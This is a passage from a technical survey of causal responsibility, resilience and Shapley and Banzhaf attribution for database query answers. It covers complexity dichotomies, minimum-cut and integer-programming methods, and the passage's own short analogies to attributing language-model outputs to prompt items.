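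Meliou and colleagues find the ranking helpful. *Sweeney Todd*, the only musical by the director the user had in mind, is at the top with the three directors, whose entries show that the surname was ambiguous. The little-known films are at the bottom. But the order also depends on how many musicals each director made. If Tim Burton had made a second one, the responsibility of *Sweeney Todd* would drop to 1/4, though the film would be just as surprising.

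In the three-item example, removing B (or C) makes the outcome depend on A, and removing A makes it depend on both B and C. Every smallest contingency set has one item, so A, B and C all have responsibility 1/2. This improves on the zeros from leave-one-out, but it doesn't reflect that A is sufficient on its own. Bertossi (2023), in *From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond*, shows the same effect with a query that checks for a path between two points, which are connected by three routes of one, two and three links. All six links have responsibility 1/3, which he calls potentially counterintuitive, since one of them connects the points directly. Responsibility depends on how many other items must be removed before the outcome depends on the item, and for every link that number is two, one for each of the other routes.

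The result also depends on which items the analyst treats as endogenous. If the analyst treats A as exogenous, no contingency set can contain it, so the outcome holds whatever happens to B and C, and nothing is a cause.

The definitions so far explain why an answer is present, which Meliou and colleagues call Why-So causality. Why-No causality explains why an answer is absent. It treats the whole existing database as exogenous and the possible rows that are missing from it as endogenous. A missing row *t* is a cause if one can add a set of other missing rows without producing the answer, and then adding *t* produces it. *Why so? or Why no?* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a user whose personal news feed has five stories about Indianapolis when she expected more. Adding the keyword for the Indy 500 race to her list of interests would raise the number to eight,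 so its absence is a possible cause.

If A, B and C are all missing, the Why-No scores differ from the Why-So scores because the sizes of the minimal supports now determine them. Adding A alone brings about the outcome, so A has responsibility 1, while B and C each need the other and have 1/2. Why-No is difficult to apply because someone has to supply the list of missing rows. For a fact that a language model failed to mention, the candidates would include every document its developers could have added to the training data.

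### Removal sets, repairs and faulty components

For monotone outcomes, an item's Why-So responsibility simplifies to 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal removal set that contains the item.

Let Γ be a smallest contingency set for *t*. Removing Γ and *t* together ends the outcome O. Suppose removing some proper subset R of Γ ∪ {*t*} also ended O. R must contain *t*, because O survives the removal of Γ and, since O is monotone, the removal of any part of Γ. But then R without *t* would be a contingency set smaller than Γ, which contradicts the choice of Γ. Therefore Γ ∪ {*t*} is a minimal removal set.

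Second, if a minimal removal set contains *t*, the rest of that set is a contingency set for *t*, because O survives when we remove the rest and ends when we remove *t* as well. The smallest contingency set for *t* therefore has one item fewer than the smallest minimal removal set containing *t*.

The first step fails for outcomes that are not monotone. Suppose a chatbot mentions goblins if the user asks for them, or if a personality prompt encourages them and no instruction forbids them. The request, the personality prompt and the prohibition are all present. Removing the request stops the chatbot from mentioning goblins, and {request} is the only minimal removal set. But if we remove both the request and the prohibition, the chatbot still mentions goblins, and this now depends on the personality prompt. The database definition would therefore give the personality prompt a responsibility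 of 1/3, even though no minimal removal set contains it and the prohibition was blocking its effect. Halpern and Pearl's original definition has the same flaw in the case of the man who loaded the unused gun, and their 2005 update avoids it in both cases.

Minimal supports and minimal removal sets determine each other through hitting-set duality. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one item from each set. For a monotone outcome, the minimal removal sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal supports, and vice versa. For example, if the minimal supports are {A} and {B, C}, the minimal removal sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, whose minimal hitting sets are again {A} and {B, C}.

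The IMDB query has six minimal supports, each pairing a director with one of his musicals. Breaking them all requires deleting, for each director, either his own row or all of his musicals, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimal removal sets. *Manon Lescaut* is only in the sets that delete all three of Humphrey Burton's musicals. The smallest of these has five rows, so the film's score is 1/5. Each additional director would double the number of sets.

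Duality also makes causes easy to identify. Meliou and colleagues prove that an item is a cause exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal support. To find a contingency set for a cause *t*, take a minimal support S that contains *t* and remove every item that is in another minimal support but not in S. This breaks every other minimal support, because none of them lies entirely within S, and leaves S intact, so the outcome now depends on *t*. The resulting contingency set is often larger than necessary, and finding the smallest can be much harder. Lineage can also include rows that are in no minimal support and so are not causes, such as a row that only satisfies a redundant condition in the query.

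Two other fields, one of them database repair, had studied these sets under different names. An integrity constraint is a rule that the data must obey, and a repair is a database that obeys the rule and differs as little as possible from the original. *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back* turns a surprising query into a rule that its answer must be no, for example "no director called Burton has made a musical". The only way to repair a violation of such a rule is to delete rows, and if exogenous rows cannot be deleted, the minimal deletions are the minimal removal sets. In the three-item example, one repair keeps only C and the other only B. The causes with the highest responsibility are the rows deleted in the repairs that delete the fewest rows. Results on the difficulty of computing repairs therefore also apply to responsibility.

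The other field is the diagnosis of faulty equipment. In Raymond Reiter's method, an engineer describes how each component behaves when it works, adds the observed behaviour of the system, and assumes that every component is working. If these statements contradict each other, at least one component must be faulty. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. A diagnosis is a set of components such that assuming they are faulty removes the contradiction. The minimal diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflict sets. When the system is a database and the unexpected observation is a query answer, the conflict sets are the supports and the minimal diagnoses are the minimal removal sets.

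Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, applies this correspondence to equipment in general. In his example, an AND gate feeds one input of an OR gate, and the OR gate outputs 0 even though its other input is 1. A working OR gate would have output 1 whatever the AND gate did, so the only minimal diagnosis is that the OR gate is faulty. A fault in the OR gate therefore has responsibility 1, and a fault in the AND gate has responsibility 0. More generally, a component is an actual cause with minimal contingency set Γ exactly when it and Γ together form a minimal diagnosis. Engineers could therefore use responsibility to rank the components that appear in different diagnoses.

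This result applies to models that specify how components behave when they work but not when they fail. In such models, assuming more faults can never restore the contradiction, which corresponds to monotonicity. Switching off a neuron, however, means replacing its activity with some value, so switching off a second neuron may undo the effect of switching off the first.

### What is lost without the causal network

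Bertossi also computes responsibility for a classifier whose inner workings are unknown, by changing its input features and observing the label. This is convenient for large neural networks, but inputs and outputs alone are not enough to detect preemption.

In their 2009 paper, Meliou and colleagues explain that causality is difficult to carry over to databases because it depends on intermediate steps, while database users care about what a query means, not how the system runs it. They give the example of Alice (A) and Bob (B) throwing rocks at a bottle. If the rocks act independently, the bottle breaks when A ∨ B is true. If Alice's rock arrives first, Bob's matters only when she does not throw, so the formula is A ∨ (¬A ∧ B). The two formulas are logically equivalent, but Bob's throw is a cause only in the first case.

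The 2009 paper tries to preserve this distinction by splitting A into two variables, which gives A₁ ∨ (¬A₂ ∧ B). Setting A₁ to false and leaving A₂ true treats Alice's rock as if it no longer broke the bottle but still kept Bob's from doing so. The formula is then false even though Bob throws, which shows that his throw did not break the bottle. The 2010 definition has no causal network and no equivalent of this split. This matters little for an ordinary conjunctive query, because one derivation of an answer does not block another.

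In a language model, one route to an answer might well cut off another. In the profit margin prompt, the model might both read sentence A and divide the figures in tables B and C, or it might divide only when it finds no stated margin. With V for "the model does the division", the two possibilities are:

```
both routes:         V = B ∧ C,         O = A ∨ V
A cuts off division: V = B ∧ C ∧ ¬A,    O = A ∨ V
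```

In both cases, O is true for the same combinations of A, B and C. All eight ways of removing items from the prompt therefore give the same results in both, and the database definition assigns each item a responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern's definition distinguishes the cases. If A cuts off the division, V is false, and holding V false makes the answer depend on A alone, so A has responsibility 1 and B and C have 0. Yuan and colleagues masked copies of a fact but could not tell which copy the model had used, because masking, like removing items from the prompt, intervenes only on the input.

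To find out, an investigator would have to locate V inside the network and either read its value or hold it fixed while removing A. The result would still depend on the choice of variables. Halpern shows that in the forest-fire example, adding variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both" turns the lightning from part of a cause into a cause under his 2015 definition. Also, if V is held at false without A, the model oddly has the figures it needs and no stated margin, but still does not divide. If the investigator rules that out as unrealistic, as Chockler and Halpern allow, A's responsibility falls back to 1/2, but B and C remain at 0.

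## How hard it is to compute responsibility for a query

Responsibility depends on the size of the smallest contingency set, and trying every possible set takes too long for all but the smallest databases. The problem is NP-hard for arbitrary causal models, so there is probably no fast method that works for all of them. Many queries do have a fast method, but it may no longer work if the query gains a line or uses the same table twice.

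### Arbitrary causal models

Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz studied Halpern and Pearl's original definition of causality in 2002. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) summarises their result. If every variable has only two values, deciding whether one event is a cause of another is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and that a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If variables can have more values, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Checking a solution to a problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ may require answers to NP questions.

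The 2005 update makes the problem harder because one has to check every subset of the contingency, and a contingency with *k* variables has 2ᵏ subsets. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the update is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even with binary variables. A cause can also consist of several events under the update, so one must also check that no smaller group of those events would be enough. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues had to define a new complexity class, D₂ᵖ, to classify this general problem.

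Computing the degree of responsibility by binary search takes little more than a few NP questions. For the 127 records behind Music, one can ask whether a row has a contingency set of at most 63 rows, then halve the remaining range and ask again, so seven questions are enough. *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation* (2026) cites proofs that computing responsibility is complete for FP^NP[log], the class of functions computable in polynomial time with logarithmically many NP questions. The proofs cover two-valued causal models under the original definition and a fixed conjunctive query. Computing responsibility for the hardest queries is therefore as hard as computing it in two-valued causal models in general.

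### Listing the causes

It is much easier to find out which rows are causes at all. Meliou and colleagues give a method that takes polynomial time for any fixed conjunctive query:

1. List every combination of rows that satisfies the query. With *n* rows and *m* lines in the query, there are at most *n*ᵐ.
2. Cross the exogenous rows out of each combination.
3. Drop every combination that contains another one.

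The rows that remain are the causes. Suppose a query asks whether any director has made a musical, and the database links two directors to *Sweeney Todd*. Tim Burton's link is exogenous, and the other, to a supposed co-director, is endogenous. Step 2 leaves the combinations {musical} and {co-director's link, musical}. Step 3 drops the second, so the co-director's link is not a cause, because the query would succeed through Tim Burton's link with or without it.

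An SQL query can also find the causes inside the database. In this example, it would return the endogenous links to musicals, except where the musical also has an exogenous link. The query needs this exception because deleting a row can create a cause. If Tim Burton's link were deleted, the co-director's link would become a cause. Meliou and colleagues also prove that an SQL query of this kind cannot compute responsibility in general, even in some cases where a polynomial-time algorithm can.

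### Responsibility as a minimum cut

That algorithm is easiest to follow with flights. Let one table list morning flights and another afternoon flights, and let the query ask whether anyone can make a journey with one change of plane:

```
Morning(x, y)
Afternoon(y, z)
```

This is the query that Meliou and colleagues write as R(x, y), S(y, z). Suppose the tables hold eight flights, all endogenous:

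| Change at | Morning flights from | Afternoon flights to |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Oslo | Cairo, Malta, Tunis |
| Rome | Oslo, Bern | Cairo, Tunis |

There are three journeys through Paris and four through Rome. The flights form a network from a source, through the cities, to a target, in which each flight is an edge with capacity 1. A cut is a set of edges whose removal disconnects the source from the target, and standard algorithms find a cut with the smallest total capacity in polynomial time. Here the smallest total is 3, reached by removing the one flight into Paris and either both flights into Rome or both flights out of it.

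*A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2015) defines the resilience of a query as the smallest number of endogenous rows whose deletion removes the answer.

To compute the responsibility of one flight, the algorithm also has to keep a journey that uses the flight:

1. Choose a journey that includes the flight.
2. Set the flight's own capacity to 0, and the capacity of every other flight on that journey to infinity.
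3. Compute the minimum cut. Its cost is the size of the smallest contingency set that leaves this journey intact.
4. Repeat for every other journey that includes the flight, and take the lowest cost.

The only journey that uses Paris–Cairo starts with Oslo–Paris, so Oslo–Paris gets infinite capacity. The cut then has to remove the flights from Paris to Malta and Tunis, plus two flights at Rome. With four flights removed, Paris–Cairo has responsibility 1/(1 + 4) = 1/5. Without the infinite capacity, the algorithm would remove Oslo–Paris, one flight instead of the two from Paris, and cancelling Paris–Cairo would then make no difference.

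| Flight | Smallest contingency set | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo–Paris | 2 | 1/3 |
| any flight to or from Rome | 2 | 1/3 |
| any flight from Paris | 4 | 1/5 |

The method works for every linear query, meaning one whose lines can be ordered so that each variable occurs only in consecutive lines. The three-line Burton query is linear because *d* occurs in the first two lines and *m* in the last two. Its exogenous rows get infinite capacity, so only cutting A blocks one route, while cutting either B or C blocks the other. The minimum cut is therefore A plus either B or C, and the resilience is 2. For each of the three items, the algorithm finds a contingency set of size 1 and a responsibility of 1/2, as before.

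### Queries that are hard

If we add evening flights and ask whether anyone can make a round trip in three flights, the third line, Evening(z, x), must return to the starting city. Each variable now appears in a different pair of lines. Three lines in a row have only two neighbouring pairs, so no order makes the query linear. A network would also contain routes that start in Oslo and end in Bern, and the cut would have to block them even though they are not round trips.

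Meliou and colleagues prove that responsibility is NP-hard for this query and two others:

```
R(x, y), S(y, z), T(z, x)
A(x), B(y), C(z), W(x, y, z)
A(x), B(y), C(z), R(x, y), S(y, z), T(z, x)
```

Freire and colleagues show how to turn 3SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem, into a set of flights for the round-trip query. A 3SAT problem has *n* variables, each true or false, and *m* clauses, such as "*v*₁ is true, or *v*₂ is false, or *v*₃ is true". The task is to choose values that satisfy every clause. For each variable, the database contains a ring of 12*m* round trips, each sharing one flight with the next. Deleting every second shared flight breaks all the trips in the ring with the fewest deletions, 6*m*. There are two ways to do this, depending on which flight one starts with, and they represent "true" and "false".

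Each clause adds a round trip made of three flights, one from each of its variables' rings. If the chosen values satisfy the clause, at least one of these flights has already been deleted, so the trip needs no further deletion. The resilience is therefore 6*mn if some choice of values satisfies every clause, and higher otherwise. A fast program for computing resilience could therefore be used to solve 3SAT, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

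### The dichotomy and its correction

In 2010, Meliou and colleagues published a dichotomy for queries that use each table only once, under which computing responsibility takes polynomial time for some queries and is NP-hard for all the rest. They classed a query as easy if two kinds of change, dissociation and domination, could make it linear. Dissociation adds variables to exogenous tables. Domination treats a table as exogenous if another endogenous table has only some of its variables. They justified domination by arguing that a smallest contingency set need never include rows from the table with more variables.

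For example, the round-trip query could have another line, Open(x), where Open is a table of the airports where a trip can start. Deleting Oslo from this table ends every round trip from Oslo, so it is at least as effective as deleting the morning flight from Oslo to Paris. The 2010 paper used this query, with different letters, as an example of an easy one.

Freire and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2010 paper, found that the argument holds for resilience but not for responsibility. Suppose we want the responsibility of the afternoon flight Rome–Cairo, and the only round trip that uses it starts in Oslo. The contingency set must leave that trip intact, so we can't delete Oslo's row in Open and have to delete flights to break the other round trips from Oslo. For this query, resilience takes polynomial time to compute, but responsibility is NP-complete except for rows in Open.

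The corrected rule requires full domination, which means that the smaller tables must together cover all the variables of the larger one, except those that do not lead to any other endogenous table. If another table, Transfer(y), lists the airports that allow a change of plane, the morning flights are fully dominated. Any morning flight that is not on the trip to be preserved has a starting point or destination that the trip's morning flight does not share, so one can delete the row for that airport instead of the flight.

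After all such tables are treated as exogenous, the difficulty depends on whether the query has a triad, which is a set of three endogenous tables where any two are linked by a chain of shared variables that avoids the variables of the third. Computing responsibility is NP-complete if there is a triad and takes polynomial time otherwise. The same test with ordinary domination determines the difficulty of computing resilience. A program can check for triads quickly from the query's text alone.

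| Query | Resilience | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| one change of plane | polynomial | polynomial |
| round trip | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| round trip, with Open(x) | polynomial | NP-complete |
| round trip, with Open(x) and Transfer(y) | polynomial | polynomial |

Finding only the main causes can be easier than ranking them all. The causes with the highest responsibility are the rows in the smallest removal sets, so Freire and colleagues find them by computing only resilience. One smallest removal set gives the first of these rows. To check whether another row belongs with them, an analyst deletes it and sees whether the resilience falls by one. In the one-change example, deleting Bern–Rome lowers the resilience from 3 to 2, while deleting Paris–Cairo leaves it at 3. For the round-trip query with Open(x), this method finds the top causes in polynomial time, though the rest of the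 ranking is hard to compute.

### Missing answers

Computing Why-No responsibility for a fixed conjunctive query always takes polynomial time. Producing a missing answer never requires adding more rows than the query has lines, so a smallest contingency set for a query with *m* lines has at most *m* − 1 rows, however large the database is. For the three-line Burton query and 1,000 candidate rows, a program has to check at most about 500,000 pairs. Why-So contingency sets have no such limit, because removing their rows must break every other derivation, and the number of derivations grows with the data.

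If the query contains a "not", producing a missing answer may require deletions as well as insertions. *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation* reports that Comer and Tannen showed how to find the smallest set of changes in polynomial time for a fixed query, even a recursive one, if "not" applies only to stored tables. The problem becomes hard when the query is part of the input and can grow with the data.

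### Using a table twice

The dichotomy does not cover self-joins, which are queries that use the same table more than once. Suppose the airline keeps a single timetable, and the query about one change of plane becomes Flight(x, y), Flight(y, z). Meliou and colleagues could not determine how hard it is to compute responsibility for this query. Later work showed that computing its resilience is NP-hard, and computing responsibility is always at least as hard. With a single timetable, a flight can be the first leg of one journey and the second leg of another, so one deletion would have to cut two edges of the network.

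Researchers have only partly classified queries with self-joins. *New Results for the Complexity of Resilience for Binary Conjunctive Queries* (2019) gives a full dichotomy for queries where exactly two lines use the same table and every table has at most two columns. It left open seven queries where three lines use the same table. *A Unified Approach for Resilience and Causal Responsibility with Integer Linear Programming* (Makhija and Gatterbauer, 2022) proves that five of these are hard, using a program that searches for small databases to serve as building blocks in a hardness proof. The program found suitable databases for all five queries in under two hours.

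*Resilience for Regular Path Queries* (Amarilli, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2024) studies queries that look for a route whose links carry labels in a given order. One such query asks for a link labelled *a*, then any number of links labelled *x*, then a link labelled *b*. Its resilience is an ordinary minimum cut. The same method works whenever the permitted routes can be defined by listing the permitted first labels, last labels and neighbouring pairs of labels. But resilience is NP-hard if the query allows only finitely many sequences of labels and, after redundant sequences are dropped, one of the remaining sequences repeats a label. Every easy query that Amarilli and colleagues know of reduces to a network flow problem.

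*The Complexity of Resilience for Digraph Queries* (Bodirsky and Semanišinová, 2026) proves that, when the table may contain duplicate rows, computing resilience is either polynomial or NP-complete for every conjunctive query on a single two-column table and for every union of such queries. Whether this holds for all conjunctive queries is still open.

### Integer programming

Makhija and Gatterbauer take a more practical approach and use the same program for easy and hard queries. They first run the query to list its supports, then write an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with whole-number variables. Their first example uses a self-join, but its supports have the same pattern as {A} and {B, C}. With a variable for each item that is 1 if the item is deleted and 0 if it is kept, the program is:

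```
minimise    A + B + C
such that   A ≥ 1
            B + C ≥ 1
```

The minimum is 2, which is the resilience. If the table holds two copies of B, the objective becomes A + 2B + C, and the best solution deletes C instead of B. Duplicates can also make easy queries hard. If Oslo appears a hundred times in the Open table, removing every copy may take more deletions than cancelling flights, so domination no longer works. With duplicates allowed, every query with a triad is hard, including both round-trip queries with Open(x).

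Integer programs are NP-hard in general, but they can be solved in polynomial time if the variables may be fractions. The answer may then be too low. For example, suppose a single timetable lists the flights Oslo–Rome, Rome–Cairo and Cairo–Oslo. Any two of them make a journey with one change, so an analyst has to delete two flights to remove every such journey. With fractions, deleting half of each flight satisfies all the constraints, for a total of only 1.5. Makhija and Gatterbauer prove that this gap never occurs for queries without self-joins whose resilience is easy. A solver therefore finishes in polynomial time on these queries, even if nobody has identified them as easy beforehand.

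Computing responsibility adds the constraint that at least one support containing the row must survive. If the program allows fractions, it can half-keep two such supports and count them as one. For example, at an airport with two flights in and four out, the smallest contingency set for an outgoing flight has three rows, but half-deleting the other five flights counts as only 2.5 deletions. Allowing fractions for the rows but not for the supports fixes this. It still takes polynomial time, because the solver can try preserving one support at a time.

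Makhija and Gatterbauer tested the method with the commercial solver Gurobi on TPC-H, a standard benchmark with tables of customers, orders and suppliers. On an easy query with five lines in a chain, it computed responsibility about 12 times faster than the earlier minimum-cut method. Computing responsibility is NP-complete in general for a query whose five lines form a closed loop, but solving time grew only polynomially in their test because key constraints in the data, such as each order belonging to one customer, excluded the difficult cases.

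On random data for the second of the three hard queries, the time for an exact answer rose steeply, but approximate answers were at most 1.6 times the exact answer. One of the approximations has a guaranteed bound. In a query with *m* lines, each support has at most *m* rows, so a fractional solution must delete at least 1/*m* of some row in it. Rounding all such rows up to full deletions breaks every support, with at most *m* times the minimum number of deletions. For more complicated queries, Makhija and Gatterbauer found it difficult even to generate random data on which the exact method took exponential time. NP-hardness describes the worst case, which ordinary databases may seldom approach.

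*Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?* (Makhija and Gatterbauer, 2024) extends the approach to removing a chosen row from a query's output with as few side effects as possible, either on the stored data or on the rest of the output. Its integer linear program again takes polynomial time on every case already known to be easy.

### What the easy cases depend on

The methods for listing causes and for explaining missing answers depend on a fixed, short query, which limits the size and number of the supports. If a query may follow any number of links, a support can be as long as the data allow. It is NP-complete to decide whether a given one-way link is a cause of a route existing between two points, because this requires deciding whether the link lies on a route that never visits the same point twice. The resilience of the same query can still be computed efficiently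 as a minimum cut.

Minimum cuts and integer programs also depend on known lineage. The minimum-cut network follows from the text of the query, and the integer program's constraints come from a complete list of supports. Nobody has such a list for a language model's training documents, so there are no constraints to give to a solver.

Even a complete list is enough only if the outcome is monotone. Otherwise, a deletion can bring about the outcome in a way that was not on the list. For example, deleting the instruction that suppresses goblins can make the model mention them.

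## Dividing credit and blame among many causes

Responsibility ranks causes but does not divide a fixed total among them. In the three-item example, A, B and C each have responsibility 1/2, for a total of 1.5. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, the six winning voters have a total responsibility of 6, and at 11–0 the total is 11/6. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, noting that the only voter in a 1–0 election has the same responsibility as each of the 100 winning voters at 100–99, although the 100 may well feel that they share it.

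Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the variables, so that an item's score is its own weight divided by the sum of its weight and that of its lightest contingency set. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and either load would break it. The weighted scores are 0.9 and 0.1. Weights make no difference if it takes both loads to break the porch, as in Chockler and Halpern's own version, where the porch can bear 999 pounds. Neither person needs a contingency set, so both have responsibility 1 (not the 1/2 given in the paper), with or without weights.

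### The Shapley value

In the early 1950s, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a total among the players of a cooperative game, in which every set of players has a "wealth", the amount they can earn together. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) applies the rule to databases. The players are the endogenous rows. A set of these rows has wealth 1 if the query returns "yes" on them plus the exogenous rows, and 0 otherwise.

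Suppose the items arrive one at a time in random order. An item's Shapley value is the average change in wealth at the moment it arrives. Three items can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Item that brings about O |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, B, A | B |

A therefore has a Shapley value of 4/6 = 2/3, and B and C have 1/6 each. Grouping the orders by the set S of items that arrive before item *i* gives the usual formula, where *n* is the number of items and *v* is the wealth:

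```
Shapley(i) = sum, over all sets S without i, of
             |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  [v(S and i) − v(S)]
```

The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the items in S come before *i*. For A, the empty set contributes 1/3, {B} and {C} contribute 1/6 each, and {B, C} contributes nothing because O already holds without A.

The Shapley value also differs among the six links in Bertossi's path example, which all had a responsibility of 1/3. The direct link gets 35/60, each link of the two-link route gets 8/60, and each link of the three-link route gets 3/60.

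The rule also works for numerical results, where there is no obvious way to apply responsibility. Livshits and colleagues give the example of a database of papers and their citations. Alice wrote two papers alone, with 20 citations between them. Cathy wrote one paper alone, with 12 citations, and another with Bob and David, with 8. The rule gives Alice 20, Cathy 14⅔, and Bob and David 2⅔ each, which adds up to the total of 40 citations.

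People also use the Shapley value to divide credit among a classifier's input features (SHAP scores) or among the stages of a model's training. Its main theoretical support is that no other rule satisfies these four axioms:

- Symmetry: two items that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Null: an item that never changes the wealth gets 0.
- Linearity: if the wealth is the sum of two other wealth functions, each item's score is the sum of its scores under those two.
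- Efficiency: the scores add up to the wealth of the full set.

To see why, take a game in which the wealth is 1 if every item of some set M is present and 0 otherwise. The null axiom gives items outside M a score of 0. Symmetry gives the items in M equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores sum to 1, so each is 1 divided by the size of M. Every game is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the scores in every other game. The three-item example is the game for {A}, plus the game for {B, C}, minus the game for {A, B, C}. Without the subtraction, the wealth would be 2 when all three items are present.

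```
A:        1   − 1/3 = 2/3
B and C:  1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6
```

### The Banzhaf value

Instead of using a random order, the Banzhaf value includes each of the other items independently with probability 1/2. For a monotone outcome, an item's value is the probability that adding it changes the outcome. Adding A changes O unless B and C are both present, so A has a value of 3/4. Adding B changes O only if C is present and A is not, so B has a value of 1/4, and so does C. The values sum to 5/4 rather than 1, so the Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency.

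Livshits and colleagues prove that this equals the "causal effect" that Bertossi describes, which is the probability of the outcome with the item present minus the probability with it absent. For A, that is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. In the path example, the links on the three routes have values of about 0.66, 0.22 and 0.09, which puts them in the same order as the Shapley value does.

In *Banzhaf Values for Facts in Query Answering*, Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues (2023) compute these values by splitting the outcome into parts that share no items. The flight example from the previous section splits this way. Paris had one morning flight in and three afternoon flights out, and Rome had two of each. The Oslo–Paris flight matters if at least one flight leaves Paris and there is no journey through Rome. The first condition holds for 7 of the 8 possible sets of flights out of Paris, and the second for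 7 of the 16 possible sets of Rome flights. No flight belongs to both groups, so we can multiply the counts, and Oslo–Paris matters in 49 of the 128 possible sets of other flights.

| Flight | Responsibility | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo–Paris | 1/3 | 49/128 |
| any flight to or from Rome | 1/3 | 27/128 |
| any flight from Paris | 1/5 | 7/128 |

Oslo–Paris now ranks above the Rome flights, because every journey through Paris depends on it, while each Rome flight has an alternative.

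### Exact values and samples

Computing responsibility requires finding one smallest contingency set, while computing the Shapley value requires counting the sets of each size that satisfy the query, which is often harder. For yes-or-no conjunctive queries that use each table only once, Livshits and colleagues prove that computing the Shapley value takes polynomial time if the query is hierarchical and is #P-hard otherwise. The same holds for the Banzhaf value. A query is hierarchical if, for any two of its variables, the atoms (references to tables) that contain one include all those that contain the other, or no atom contains both.

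The query about one change of plane is hierarchical because the city where the passenger changes appears in both lines. The three-line Burton query is not hierarchical, because *d* and *m* share the middle line but each also appears in a line without the other. This is the smallest pattern that makes the Shapley value hard to compute, even though responsibility for the same query can be computed with just a minimum cut. However, the hardness proofs rely on exogenous rows. According to *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation*, nobody knows whether any conjunctive query remains #P-hard when all rows are endogenous.

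Abramovich and colleagues show that even deciding which of two rows has the higher Banzhaf value is hard for non-hierarchical queries, assuming a conjecture about approximate counting. Their methods did much better than the worst case in tests of over 300 queries on three datasets, including IMDB. Their exact method succeeded in 42% to 99% of the cases where an earlier method had failed to finish within an hour, depending on the dataset. A variant that stops early returns an interval certain to contain the true value.

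Sampling is a simpler alternative. To estimate a row's Shapley value, one repeats two steps:

1. Put the endogenous rows in a random order.
2. Run the query on the rows before the chosen one (plus the exogenous rows), then again with the chosen row added. Count a success if the answer changes from no to yes.

The estimate is the share of random orders that count as successes. About 18,500 orders are enough to get within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence, however large the database is.

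An error of 0.01 is too large for a row whose value is 0.001, but Livshits and colleagues also obtain a guarantee on the relative error. This is possible because, for a fixed conjunctive query, a nonzero Shapley value cannot be extremely small. A row in a minimal support of *k* rows brings about the answer in every order where the other *k* − 1 rows come first and it comes next. For a three-line query with 127 endogenous rows, this happens in at least about one order in a million. That minimum shrinks only polynomially as the database grows, so the number of samples needed grows polynomially, though it can still run into the millions.

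The sampling scheme needs only the query's result on each set of rows, not the query's text, so it also works for a language model if one can remove the items and run the model again. The relative guarantee does not carry over, because it depends on a limit on the size of minimal supports.

### Whether the axioms settle the matter

Bienvenu and colleagues accept the Shapley value for numerical queries but argue that the axioms don't single it out for yes-or-no queries. The axioms are about games, and a yes-or-no query becomes a game only when we code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The symmetry and null axioms still make sense after this step, but linearity does not, because two queries that both return "yes" add up to 2, which no yes-or-no query can return.

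Efficiency does have a meaning, but Bienvenu and colleagues question whether it is desirable. The scores add up to 1 however many ways there are to reach the answer, so adding another way changes every score. Suppose Tim Burton had made a second musical, recorded in a row E that is also sufficient for O. A's Shapley value would fall from 2/3 to 5/12, and B's from 1/6 to 1/12, though nothing about *Sweeney Todd* or *Candide* would have changed.

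Bienvenu and colleagues keep symmetry and a stronger form of the null axiom, under which every item in a minimal support must score above zero. They add two requirements. Other things being equal, an item should score higher if its minimal supports are smaller, and also if it has more of them. Responsibility violates the first requirement because it gives A no advantage over B and C. It also violates the second. Suppose Paris has one flight in and one out, and Rome has one in and two out. The flight into Rome is part of two journeys and the flight into Paris is part of only one, but both have responsibility 1/2.

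"Other things being equal" is hard to define because supports can overlap. The formal version requires matching each support of the lower-scoring item to a support of the same size or smaller from the other item, in a way that respects the overlaps.

### Scores from minimal supports

These requirements suggest a direct definition. A weighted sum of minimal supports adds up a weight for every minimal support that contains the item, with smaller supports weighing more. The simplest weight is 1 divided by the size of the support:

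```
score(i) = sum, over all minimal supports M that contain i, of 1/|M|
```

If the minimal supports are {A} and {B, C}, dividing one unit of credit per support equally among its items gives A 1, and B and C 1/2 each. The total is 2, the number of minimal supports. The polynomial A + BC also evaluates to 2 in the counting semiring, but deleting any one item lowers that value to 1, so the change in the count doesn't distinguish A from B or C.

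These numbers apply when all the items are endogenous, as the sentence and tables in the profit margin prompt are. The formula of Bienvenu and colleagues also counts exogenous rows towards the size of a support. Both supports in the film database have three rows, so A, B and C tie again at 1/3. To keep A ahead, an analyst has to count only the endogenous rows.

The next table does so for the full IMDB example, in which each of six musicals pairs with its director.

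| Row | Responsibility | Shapley value | Minimal supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphrey Burton | 1/3 | 0.27 | 3/2 |
| David Burton | 1/3 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Tim Burton | 1/3 | 0.11 | 1/2 |
| *Sweeney Todd* | 1/3 | 0.11 | 1/2 |
| each film by David Burton | 1/4 | 0.07 | 1/2 |
| each film by Humphrey Burton | 1/5 | 0.05 | 1/2 |

Both alternatives put Humphrey Burton first, because he directed three of the six musicals. This is arguably more useful than a three-way tie, since it points the user to a director she did not have in mind. But the minimal-support scores are the same for every film, because each film is in exactly one pair.

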